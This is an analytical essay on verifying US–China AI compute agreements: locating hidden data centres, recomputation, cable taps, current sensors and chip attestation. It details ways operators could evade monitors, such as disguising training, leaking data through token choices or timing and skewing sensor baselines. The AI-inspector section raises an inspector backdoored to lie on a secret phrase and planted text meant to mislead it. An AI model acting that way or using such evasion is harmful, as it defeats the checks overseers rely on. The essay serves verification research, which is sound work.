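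Three months later, on 22 July 2026, the White House's top technology official, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. If true, this supports the reader's view. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100 and which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Kratsios linked the servers to Kimi K3, but he said only "likely", and Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained the model on Alibaba's chips. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot used different machines for different stages. That week the Commerce Department was still investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips, according to Schwartz in The Information.

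Moonshot may not have broken any law by using chips in Thailand. Chinese companies are not allowed to buy Blackwell chips, but renting them abroad appears to be legal unless the proposed Remote Access Security Act takes effect, according to Tom's Hardware. The case also offers little evidence that early warning works, because Kratsios made his claim about a week after Moonshot released the model. American intelligence may have known sooner, but under an agreement someone would need to act on such knowledge during the training.

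Rented chips should be the easiest of the four rows to control, because the United States could require American cloud companies to identify their large customers, though it doesn't at present. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest of these companies how much of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. Other owners or their governments would have to cooperate. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrives there. Later that year Malaysia looked into a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the finished models home. According to Fortune (2025), the engineers worked for a Chinese company that might have been getting round American export controls. A register of chips wouldn't reveal such a case,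 because the chips would be where they should be and only the customer would be unexpected.

### Satellites and heat

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, construction work and power lines, and infrared sensors can pick up some of the heat. Neither method needs China's permission. How well they work depends mainly on the size of the data centre, as these figures from Koopmanschap and Barten show.

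| H100-class chips | Power | What the cooling looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units, like those of many ordinary shops and offices |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW and may fail below that. The evidence for this boundary is thin and comes largely from a computer program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide any of the data centres in the sample. The detection rate also does not measure false alarms. If such a program wrongly flagged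 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 innocent sites to rule out.

The 20,000 chips in the example would draw 28 MW, so satellites should detect them if they were all in one ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state that tried to conceal a site could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger number would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment, and that intelligence agencies may see more than the public does.

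Chinese chips would be somewhat easier to spot than American ones because they use more electricity for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch estimated this from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, and Huawei's disclosures. The site's computers draw 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a hidden stock of Huawei chips equal to 20,000 H100s would need about 42 MW.

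Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building, so a state could put undeclared chips in a known data centre. By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to a Chinese institute cited in Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Aircraft and drones could take sharper pictures, but these would also show only the outside, and China can keep such flights out of its airspace.

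### Electricity and construction records

A data centre that trains models draws roughly the same power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. An analyst with a power company's records could look for large, steady loads and make a list of places to visit. The list would include many innocent customers, such as refrigerated warehouses, some factories, and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in its own country. There were also between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, according to an estimate that probably left out many in China.

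The list gets longer as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, work that takes 28 MW today would take about 11 MW in two years, which is close to the size at which satellites start to miss data centres.

In China, state-owned companies run the grid, so power records would come from the state under suspicion and would be weak evidence on their own. They might still be useful as a check on other claims, since false records would have to agree with the declared chips, the satellite images and what inspectors saw at the sites. But a state could also generate power away from the public grid, which the records would not cover.

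Published documents have revealed a surprising amount about China's data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg had used investment filings and tenders to identify plans for 39 data centres with 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred China from buying. About 80,500 of the chips were planned for a single state-owned site in Xinjiang. The plans don't prove that the chips arrived, but the owners evidently saw no need to hide them. A secret state project is unlikely to invite bids, and China could stop publishing such documents if they became evidence against it. The documents are therefore most useful for establishing what existed before an agreement, and analysts would do well to collect them now.

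### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

A government could also try to learn about a hidden site from people who build, supply or use it. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute through intercepted communications, human sources, images and chip accounting. It compares this with how they track nuclear material to support the IAEA. The institute thinks the agencies would probably have to do much of the checking if the United States needed an agreement before better verification tools were ready.

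Intercepted messages might reveal an order for cooling equipment or an engineer's complaint about a failed training run. A human source might know what a building is for, which a photograph can't show. Both kinds of evidence are hard to use in public. Baker and colleagues note that other countries can't easily verify an intelligence agency's claims, and an agency that explains how it knows may lose its source. A country accused on secret evidence can deny the accusation, as China could with a claim like the one about Thailand.

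Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as two further ways of checking, either of which could in principle expose any kind of violation. Neither needs new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them reports it. If the state picks people who are ten times less likely to talk, the chance falls to 18%. If only 50 people know, each with the original 1% chance of reporting, it is about 39%.

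In China the lower figures are more realistic. Someone who told foreigners about a secret state project could be prosecuted for spying, and relatives who stayed behind might suffer for it. An agreement could oblige both governments to protect whistleblowers, but informants would then depend on the government they had accused. A safe route out of the country or a way to report anonymously would help more.

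Mandatory interviews could reduce the danger to individuals, because engineers wouldn't have to volunteer. Inspectors could question many people separately and look for contradictions, for example about where a team worked last spring. The state could prepare its witnesses, but it is harder to keep 200 stories consistent than 20. The state would also have to explain where its best researchers had gone if they stopped publishing or changed jobs. These checks depend on secret projects needing many people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that AI systems may come to do most AI research, in which case far fewer humans would have anything to report.

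### Training spread over many small sites

A state that wanted to hide its chips from satellites could split them among small, connected data centres. Google trained its Gemini models across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect other developers to be able to do the same over slower connections. In their example, a state splits a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site. A government could afford to split the run even if that made it 30% more expensive.

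This is more a forecast than a finding. At the time, most of the published successes with slow connections were small academic experiments, and Google has unusually fast links between its data centres. Still, a verifier would be unwise to count on the technique failing.

Splitting a project also carries a risk for the cheat, because each extra site could be found. If each of 20 small sites has a 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that at least one is found is 64%. Splitting would then make sense only if a single large site had a more than 64% chance of being found. The 20,000 chips in the example would need only four sites of 5,000, and at the same 5% each, the chance that at least one is found is about 19%. So splitting helps a modest secret project much more than a giant one, unless the discovery of one site leads investigators to the rest.

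### The odds of finding a secret site

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis comes closest to a published estimate of these odds, but it gives the sizes at which methods start to fail and no probabilities, so any estimate has to rest mostly on assumptions. Suppose that in a year satellites have a 30% chance of exposing the site with 20,000 chips, human sources 30%, trade records 20% and power records 10%. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. In the earlier example, that would deter a state that gains 10 from cheating, since a 25% risk is enough, but not a state that gains 90, since deterring it takes a 75% risk.

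The methods may not be independent, though, and training lasts 90 days rather than a year. At the same rate of discovery, the chance of finding the site in that time is about 23%. The checking side has better odds if the other state still has to build the site, because satellites, suppliers and workers could also reveal it during the many months of construction. Those extra months would not be available if the state had hidden its chips before it signed.

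## Checking what a declared data centre computes

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to work out what its chips are doing. They can expose false entries in the operator's records by re-running a sample of the recorded work. To find missing entries, they need evidence from outside the records, and researchers have looked for it mainly in network traffic and electric current.

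### Re-running a sample of the records

Take the data centre with 10,000 chips from the earlier examples, which may run inference but not train models. Suppose it has 1,250 machines with eight chips each, and the operator divides its records into segments that each cover one machine for one hour. Over 90 days that makes 2.7 million segments. Recomputation then takes four steps:

1. The operator calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of each segment's inputs, outputs and model weights, and sends it to the checking side straight away. The data stay with the operator.
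2. The checking side picks some segments at random.
3. The operator sends the data for those segments to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have examined and secured. The cluster confirms that the data match the fingerprints, repeats the work and compares the results.
4. The cluster reports whether the results match. Nothing else leaves it.

The operator has to hand over the fingerprints before it learns which segments the other side has picked. Otherwise it could prepare honest data for those segments and cheat on the rest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to train or run a model they can't inspect. The paper recommends starting the checks only after training has finished, because an operator could learn from early checks which parts are checked less.

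Each verdict is one bit, so even 3,200 verdicts a day would give the checking side at most 400 bytes, while the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte. The cluster itself is a greater danger to the operator's secrets, because it has to handle weights and customer data in readable form. The operator needs to be sure no copy gets out. The checking side also has to trust the cluster, which someone could have rigged to report a match every time. The checking side could test for rigging by submitting some segments it knows to be false. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things engineers still have to build.

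### How many segments to re-run

If the cluster re-runs 1% of the segments, each false segment has a 99% chance of escaping. A violation that touches 300 segments goes unnoticed only if all 300 escape, so the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

For a violation that touches 30 segments the chance is 26%, and for one that touches three it is only 3%.

Large violations take little computation to catch. If the operator secretly trained on 1,000 of its chips for the whole 90 days, it would have to falsify a tenth of its 2.7 million segments. The cluster would need to re-run only 29 random segments for a 95% chance of including at least one false one, which would take a single machine 29 hours. The same number would be enough for a data centre ten times as large if a tenth of its segments were false, because the chance of detection depends on the share of false segments, not the total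 number of segments. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 random samples give a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports only one record in a thousand.

Small changes to a training run are harder to catch than large ones. For a model with 8 billion weights, Jin and colleagues calculate that re-running 5% of the work would have a 99% chance of exposing an operator that skipped half of the training steps. If the operator instead altered a tenth of the weights in a single step, even re-running half of the work would have only a 50% chance of exposing it.

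Checks are more effective when the verifier knows where a violation would appear. If an operator had slipped in harmful examples, making up a tenth of all training examples, re-running a random 20% of the work would catch this 36% of the time. Re-running 10% of just the parts that take in new data would catch it 98% of the time. This could help enforce a rule against training on dangerous biological data, although a real developer might need far fewer harmful examples.

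All of this works only if a false segment fails the re-run. To pass off secret training as serving customers, an operator would need believable customer questions and the answers the declared model would have given. Producing those answers takes about as much computing as serving real customers, which leaves little for the secret training. The operator's best chance is to produce them with less computing, for example by using a compressed version of the model, and to train on the chips this frees. The verifier must therefore be able to tell a compressed model from the declared one.

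### Why honest re-runs give different results

Checking what a data centre computes is difficult because two runs of the same model often give different results, even when the operator is honest. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference can lead the model to produce a different word, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

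Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can answer the same question differently even when set to always pick the most likely word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model with that setting produced 80 different answers. A mismatch alone therefore proves nothing, and checkers have to either allow for small differences or eliminate them.

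Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, allows for rounding differences. A language model gives every possible token a score, and the software usually adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the checker use the same random numbers, an honest operator's choices can differ only because of rounding. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. When tokens don't match, DiFR measures how far the operator's token is below the checker's choice in total score. Running a different model causes more and larger gaps than rounding does, which shows up in the average over many tokens.

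The tests used three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights and about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but ran on different chips or software. Others cheated, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The table shows how much text DiFR needed to separate cheating from honest set-ups almost perfectly, with false alarms held to 1%.

| What the operator changed | Tokens needed |
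|---|---|
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | A few hundred, or a few thousand for the largest model on mixed chips |
| Compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits | Typically 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Made word choice slightly more random | A few thousand on matching chips, but not reliable for the largest model on mixed chips |

Combining the scores differently fixed the failure in the last row. The method adds no overhead for the operator, and the verifier can process a finished answer several times faster than the operator can write one. A second version of DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But an operator could pass that test with text from any source if it then ran the text through the declared model.

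These are strong results for catching a cloud company that saves money by running a cheaper model, but an agreement between rivals would require more. With 3,200 checks a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest operator would trigger 32 alarms a day, so the cluster would have to repeat each suspicious check on a longer sample before it reported a mismatch. The checker also needs the model's weights to re-run it. The abstract of *DiFR* for the 2026 ICML conference limits the method to open-weight models, and for secret models the trusted cluster would have to hold the weights.

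Any tolerance also leaves room for cheating. Jin and colleagues found that ordinary rounding errors in 16-bit inference could be as large as the changes an attacker needed to alter a model's output. They recommend using at least 32 bits, but AI chips get much of their speed from using fewer.

### Reproducing every rounding error

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, would remove the tolerance. Rounding is nearly always repeatable if the checker knows five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chip handled together at each step. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. When all five stayed the same, Cankaya got results that were identical to the last bit, except with some software for compressed models, where parts of a sum arrive in an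 unpredictable order.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. China could use such a program to check work on American chips that it is not allowed to buy. The computing power needed looks manageable. Checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would take about three high-end processors based on the arithmetic alone, and Cankaya would multiply this by at least ten because imitation is slow.

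So far the program covers only inference on Nvidia chips. Someone would have to repeat the work for Huawei's chips before it could help with data centres that use them. Training adds more of the unpredictable sums, but developers can avoid them. Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer to, because doing so makes training more stable.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes another way to check training. The company that trains the model logs its rounding decisions, and an auditor uses the log to repeat the training. If the two end up with different weights, they compare fingerprints of the weights from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run with a million steps, they would find the disputed step after about 20 comparisons. But the auditor has to repeat the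 whole run, which would be far too expensive for a leading model.

AFTUNE avoids this by re-running small blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It slowed the further training of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, by 11% to 36%, and produced 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. A company training a leading model would therefore probably have to keep much sparser records and reconstruct the rest when asked.

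### Watching the cables

None of these methods can find work that is missing from the records, because the checking side can only pick segments from those records. Network taps help because a model trained in secret is of little use elsewhere until someone gets it out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design for tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

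The device fingerprints all the traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. The verifier can later pick any fingerprint, and the operator must then send the original traffic to a trusted cluster, along with the work that supposedly produced it. If the operator had smuggled out the weights of a secret model disguised as answers to customers, re-running the customers' questions would not reproduce that traffic.

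Unusually, the design needs no processor that both sides trust. One would be very hard to obtain, because either side might have tampered with it in the factory. The device instead uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that each side gets its own copy of the signal. The operator can use its copy to confirm that only fingerprints reach the checking side, and the checking side can use splitters to confirm that the operator's equipment has not altered the fingerprints.

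The operator could also hide messages in the technical labels on each packet of data, or in the timing of the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device would overwrite the free parts of the labels with random numbers and send the packets on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from controlling the random numbers, each would commit to its own number before either revealed one, and the device would then combine the two.

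Fingerprints can reveal confidential text if each one covers too little of it. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the checking side could fingerprint all of them in advance and read the answers by matching fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or combining many packets in one fingerprint.

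Nobody has yet built the complete device, but splitters and fast fingerprinting hardware are on sale, stock exchanges use similar taps to monitor trading, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet labels at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

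A bigger problem is that an operator could still smuggle data out. If the checking side tolerates rounding differences, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing between answers that both pass. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to get a terabyte of weights out in under three days. Exact re-running would largely prevent this, so the tap depends heavily on Cankaya's other project.

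The operator could also fake hardware failures and use when an answer breaks off as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Leaking a large model at that rate would take millions of years, but 1,000 bits is enough for a sentence such as "the second training method worked better". The tap is therefore much better at stopping an operator from exporting a secret model than at stopping secret research. An operator could also use a secret model inside the data centre to design the next one, and send nothing out until much later. The design also assumes that someone watches the building, since an employee could walk out with a drive.

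Taps on the cables between chips would address some of this. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, regardless of how much data leaves the building. Baker and colleagues treat such taps as a separate layer of verification, but they list it as an open problem how to use this traffic to prove that a cluster ran only what its operator declared. Cankaya and colleagues are working on a design.

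### Measuring electric current

A chip draws current whenever it works, so a current sensor can reveal secret work even if no data leave the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. They clamped a coil around its power cables to pick up the current's magnetic field without touching the wires. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open models, or did one of 25 other things, such as standing idle.

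A program sorted the samples into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip regularly pauses its calculations to update the weights. During each update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it briefly draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which broadly involved spreading out the updates, slowing the chip down or mixing training with real inference. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from samples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which hid brief updates to a small part of the model among long stretches of inference. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during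 an update raised this to at least 98%.

Chips also report their own power use, so inspectors could use these readings instead of installing coils. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy with such readings on nine types of chip, but only 43% against the best disguise. The operator's own software produces the readings, so it could replay old ones from a day when the operator ran what it had declared. A coil owned by the checking side doesn't have this weakness, but inspectors would have to install it and probably guard it.

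### A sensor that learns only permitted work

Programs that learn what training looks like may miss training that is disguised in a way nobody anticipated. In November 2026 Kimpson tested the opposite approach, again on one H200. The program learned only from recordings of permitted work, which were of an idle chip and a small language model answering questions, and flagged anything else.

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. On a test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training among ordinary inference, and the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

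The chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so its true false-alarm rate while answering questions could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to over 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips. Inspectors could handle this by checking how many chips raise an alarm at the same time. At that rate, if each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about three chips would be in false alarm at any moment, whereas secret training on 1,000 chips should set off nearly all of them at once. This works only if false alarms on different chips are independent, but a software update could change the current in every chip on the same day.

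The recordings of permitted work are the weakest point. Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the program's alarm threshold, equivalent to 90 seconds of training in half an hour. The program then missed the best-hidden training completely. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so inspectors would have seen no sign of the problem, even if they had run an easy test. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings, and later test the program with training as hard to spot as the kind they fear. They would also need recordings from several days, because a short recording from a single day led to false alarms on 29% of the samples of the same work on other days.

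Kimpson also tested two detection programs published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One caught all the training that ran alongside permitted inference, but it also flagged every sample in which the chip was reading a question before answering it. The other rarely made that mistake but missed all of the best-hidden training. The programs transferred poorly even though both studies used the same type of chip, which is discouraging. Kimpson's approach learns on the chip it will monitor, so it doesn't have to transfer, but it needs a recording of every kind of work the operator might declare. The test covered one model with 168 million weights, while a cloud company may run hundreds of much larger ones.

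An alarm from Kimpson's program means only that the chip did something undeclared. The program raised the alarm almost constantly while the chip did harmless work unrelated to AI. Inspectors would need to follow up, for instance by asking the operator to re-run what it claims the chip was doing. Kimpson also cites a study with Baker and Graham which found that power use gives a much tighter limit on hidden computing when inspectors can re-run the declared work.

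The operator may worry that a coil could also reveal the structure and weights of its models, since other researchers have recovered these from similar signals. A slower sensor would probably reveal less. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 readings, their program worked almost as well, so inspectors may not need the detailed recordings that would be most useful to a spy.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

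A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The statement might be "the model with this fingerprint gives this answer to this question". The verifier checks the proof mathematically, so the weights never have to leave the operator's machines and nobody needs to build a trusted cluster.

Such proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. By one extrapolation, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days, whereas the model could write it in about a minute. Proofs of training are even harder to produce, and Jin and colleagues found that the one system they cite for language models works only when the developer adjusts a small fraction of the weights.

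Sampling would reduce the computing time. At 803 seconds per proof, one machine would need about 30 days to prove 3,200 randomly chosen passes, and 30 machines would need about a day. That might be manageable for a small model, but leading models are many times larger. Like recomputation, a proof covers only what the operator has declared, so a proof about one chip does not show what other chips are doing.

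### AI inspectors

A perfect match between the records and the re-run shows only that the recorded work took place. Someone still has to decide whether the rule allows that work, which may require reading the code and training data. A human inspector could do this but would remember any trade secrets they saw.

An AI inspector might avoid that problem. Both sides would agree on a model and load it into a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The model would read the operator's files and answer one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this training data contain any of the forbidden virus research?" The cluster would release the answer, then erase its copy of the model and everything the model had read. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a thousand freely chosen questions could reveal a lot, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

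Each side would have reason to distrust the inspector. The side that supplied it could have trained it to give a false answer whenever its input contains a secret phrase. The operator could plant text in its files that misleads the inspector, or write its code so that the forbidden part is hard to recognise. Once the cluster has erased the inspector, nobody can query it about its answer. The sides could each supply an inspector and investigate further if the two disagree. They could also test the inspectors on files that contain known violations. An inspector that misses a fifth of violations has a 99% chance of missing at least one in a test of 20 such files.

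Such tests work only for violations that somebody knows how to create and label, like a virus sequence in a data set. They would not help with a rule about a developer's reasons for using reinforcement learning.

### What each method reveals and costs

The methods differ most in how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | What the checking side receives | Main cost | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
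| Re-running inference | Match or mismatch | A trusted cluster and stored records | Open models on a few chips; exact imitation of a model with 4 billion weights |
| Re-running training | Match or mismatch | Training 11% to 36% slower, and a lot of storage | Further training of models with up to 14 billion weights |
| Tap on outside cables | Fingerprints of traffic | Storage, guards and a trusted cluster | Separate parts and a slow simulation |
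| Current sensors | Electrical recordings, unless a trusted cluster analyses them | A sensor for each chip, and inspectors to protect it | One chip at a time |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof alone | About half an hour for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights | Small models |
| AI inspectors | One answer | A trusted cluster and a model that both sides accept | Mostly an idea |

Re-running inference is the most mature method and reveals little confidential information, but it depends on a complete record. Sensors that measure electrical current are the best available test of whether the record is complete, and inspectors could install them without seeing code or weights. The obvious next experiment is to combine the two methods on a few hundred chips, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to find it. This would show whether false alarms are independent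 across chips, which a test on a single chip cannot show.

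## Trusting hardware that the other side may have built

AI chips could report on their own work, which would be simpler than re-running samples of it or attaching sensors to power cables. But such a report is only as reliable as the chip, and nobody can check its billions of microscopic parts by eye. The United States and its partners design and make most leading AI chips, while Huawei and other Chinese companies design China's own. Each government might therefore have to rely on the other side's chips, and its worries would depend on whose chips are in whose data centre.

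| Chips and data centre | Main worry of the checking side | Main worry of the checked side |
|---|---|---|
| American chips in the United States, checked by China | The maker built them to give false reports | Few worries about the chips themselves |
| Chinese chips in China, checked by the United States | The maker built them to give false reports | Few worries about the chips themselves |
| American chips in China, checked by the United States | The operator has altered them | They could spy, reveal their location or shut down |

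The last arrangement would suit American inspectors best, but it is becoming less common. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington still allowed it to sell there. The more China relies on its own chips, the less American inspectors can learn from features built into American ones.

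### Chips that vouch for their own work

Three existing features could help show what a chip has been doing. The first, secure boot, controls which software a chip starts with. A small program that the maker stores permanently in the chip checks the digital signature on the next program before running it, and that program then checks the one after it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. If someone has changed the software, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't run it.

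The second feature, confidential computing, protects a computation from whoever operates the machine. The chip runs it in a protected area and encrypts the data that leave that area, so a cloud company can't read its customer's files.

The third is a signed report, or attestation. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

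Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model's safety without exposing secrets. Under an agreement, each chip could sign a certificate for every job, recording the code, data and model it used. To stop an operator from discarding the certificate for a forbidden job, the chip could keep a count of the certificates it has signed, which can only go up. A chip that signs one certificate an hour will have signed 2,160 after 90 days, so if the operator hands over only 2,100, inspectors know that 60 are missing.

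These certificates could be more precise than any outside sensor, because the chip handles the code and data directly. But an operator might disguise a model's weights as ordinary data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open problem.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that someone used the right key. To trust the report, the checking side also has to assume that the maker kept no copy of the key, that the chip calculates fingerprints correctly, and that the maker will not approve software that produces false reports. If a Chinese maker had kept copies of its keys, it could sign reports that the chips were running customer service while they were training a model, and American inspectors would find nothing wrong with the signatures. China would have the same problem with reports from Nvidia's chips in American data centres.

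A chipmaker could also understate how fast its chips are. If 10,000 chips ran a quarter faster than their published speed, the operator could account for all the declared capacity and still have the equivalent of 2,500 more chips running at the published speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, which would give a rough check.

Even if the maker is honest, a state that operates the chips can take them apart in a laboratory. Companies designed these features mainly to counter ordinary commercial threats, and their record is mixed even against those. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and secure start-up technologies.

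The count partly reflects the fact that people are looking for flaws, and some products have improved. Breaking secure boot on iPhones was common in the early 2010s but is now difficult on phones with current software. Security on AI chips may be at an earlier stage. Baker and colleagues found that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia's AI chips lacked a separate area reserved for security functions. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security.

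New software can fix many flaws, but not those in the permanent parts of a chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think that, without a major effort, on-chip methods will probably have flaws that let a state get round them, although they don't rule out that existing features are good enough. The Institute for Progress wants Nvidia's confidential computing to be strengthened before anyone relies on it for an agreement.

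### A second processor in a sealed box

One way to avoid relying entirely on the AI chip's own security is to put a separate processor beside it. Researchers call this approach flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can access everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory.

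If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors make both processors erase their secrets, including the key for signing reports. The chip might still work afterwards, but it could no longer be used to prove compliance with the rules. In a harsher version, the device would also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

The guarantee processor could either report on the chip's work or control it. Suppose an agreement allows chips to work together only in groups of 16, to prevent large-scale training. The guarantee processors could encrypt all traffic between chips and share the keys only within each group, so chips outside a group could not decrypt its traffic. If negotiators later changed the limit, a software update could apply the new limit without replacing the chips.

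*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends keeping the processor and the enclosure separate, partly because different parties may need to make them, such as an American company and a Chinese one. The processor also needs its own reliable clock, since an operator who could turn back the time could escape any rule with a deadline. The processor still depends on accurate measurements from the AI chip, so it reduces the need to trust the chip's maker but doesn't remove it.

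FlexHEG is still mainly a design. The Institute for Progress wrote in August 2026 that most promising verification technologies had not yet become working prototypes, and Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop tamper-proof server enclosures. The most capable versions of FlexHEG would require companies to redesign the hardware around their AI chips.

The main objection is that a device able to stop forbidden work could also stop permitted work. If Washington controlled the rules for chips in China, it could shut down Chinese banks and hospitals in a crisis, and so could anyone who stole its signing key. A government could also use the controls against its own citizens or companies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. China would probably want to be one of them, and it could then block action against its own violations.

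Baker and colleagues also describe a way to keep most of the benefit without giving the checking side a veto. Each chip would need regular licences to keep running at full speed, but a small number of the checked side's own chips would issue them. The other side would know which chips these were and monitor their messages. A secret data centre would need licences too, and issuing them would reveal it. China could then keep its computers running without US approval, but not secretly. Someone might still sabotage the chips that issue licences, so the proposal includes spares kept in secure places.

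### Seals, shared designs and dismantled chips

A simpler enclosure would only show whether someone had opened it. Inspectors could check a random sample of these tamper-evident enclosures for damage, with the host's staff beside them to make sure they did nothing else. Security cameras could monitor the rest. Such an enclosure can't wipe a key or disable a chip, so it gives the other side no power over the data centre. But inspectors would learn of tampering only after it had happened.

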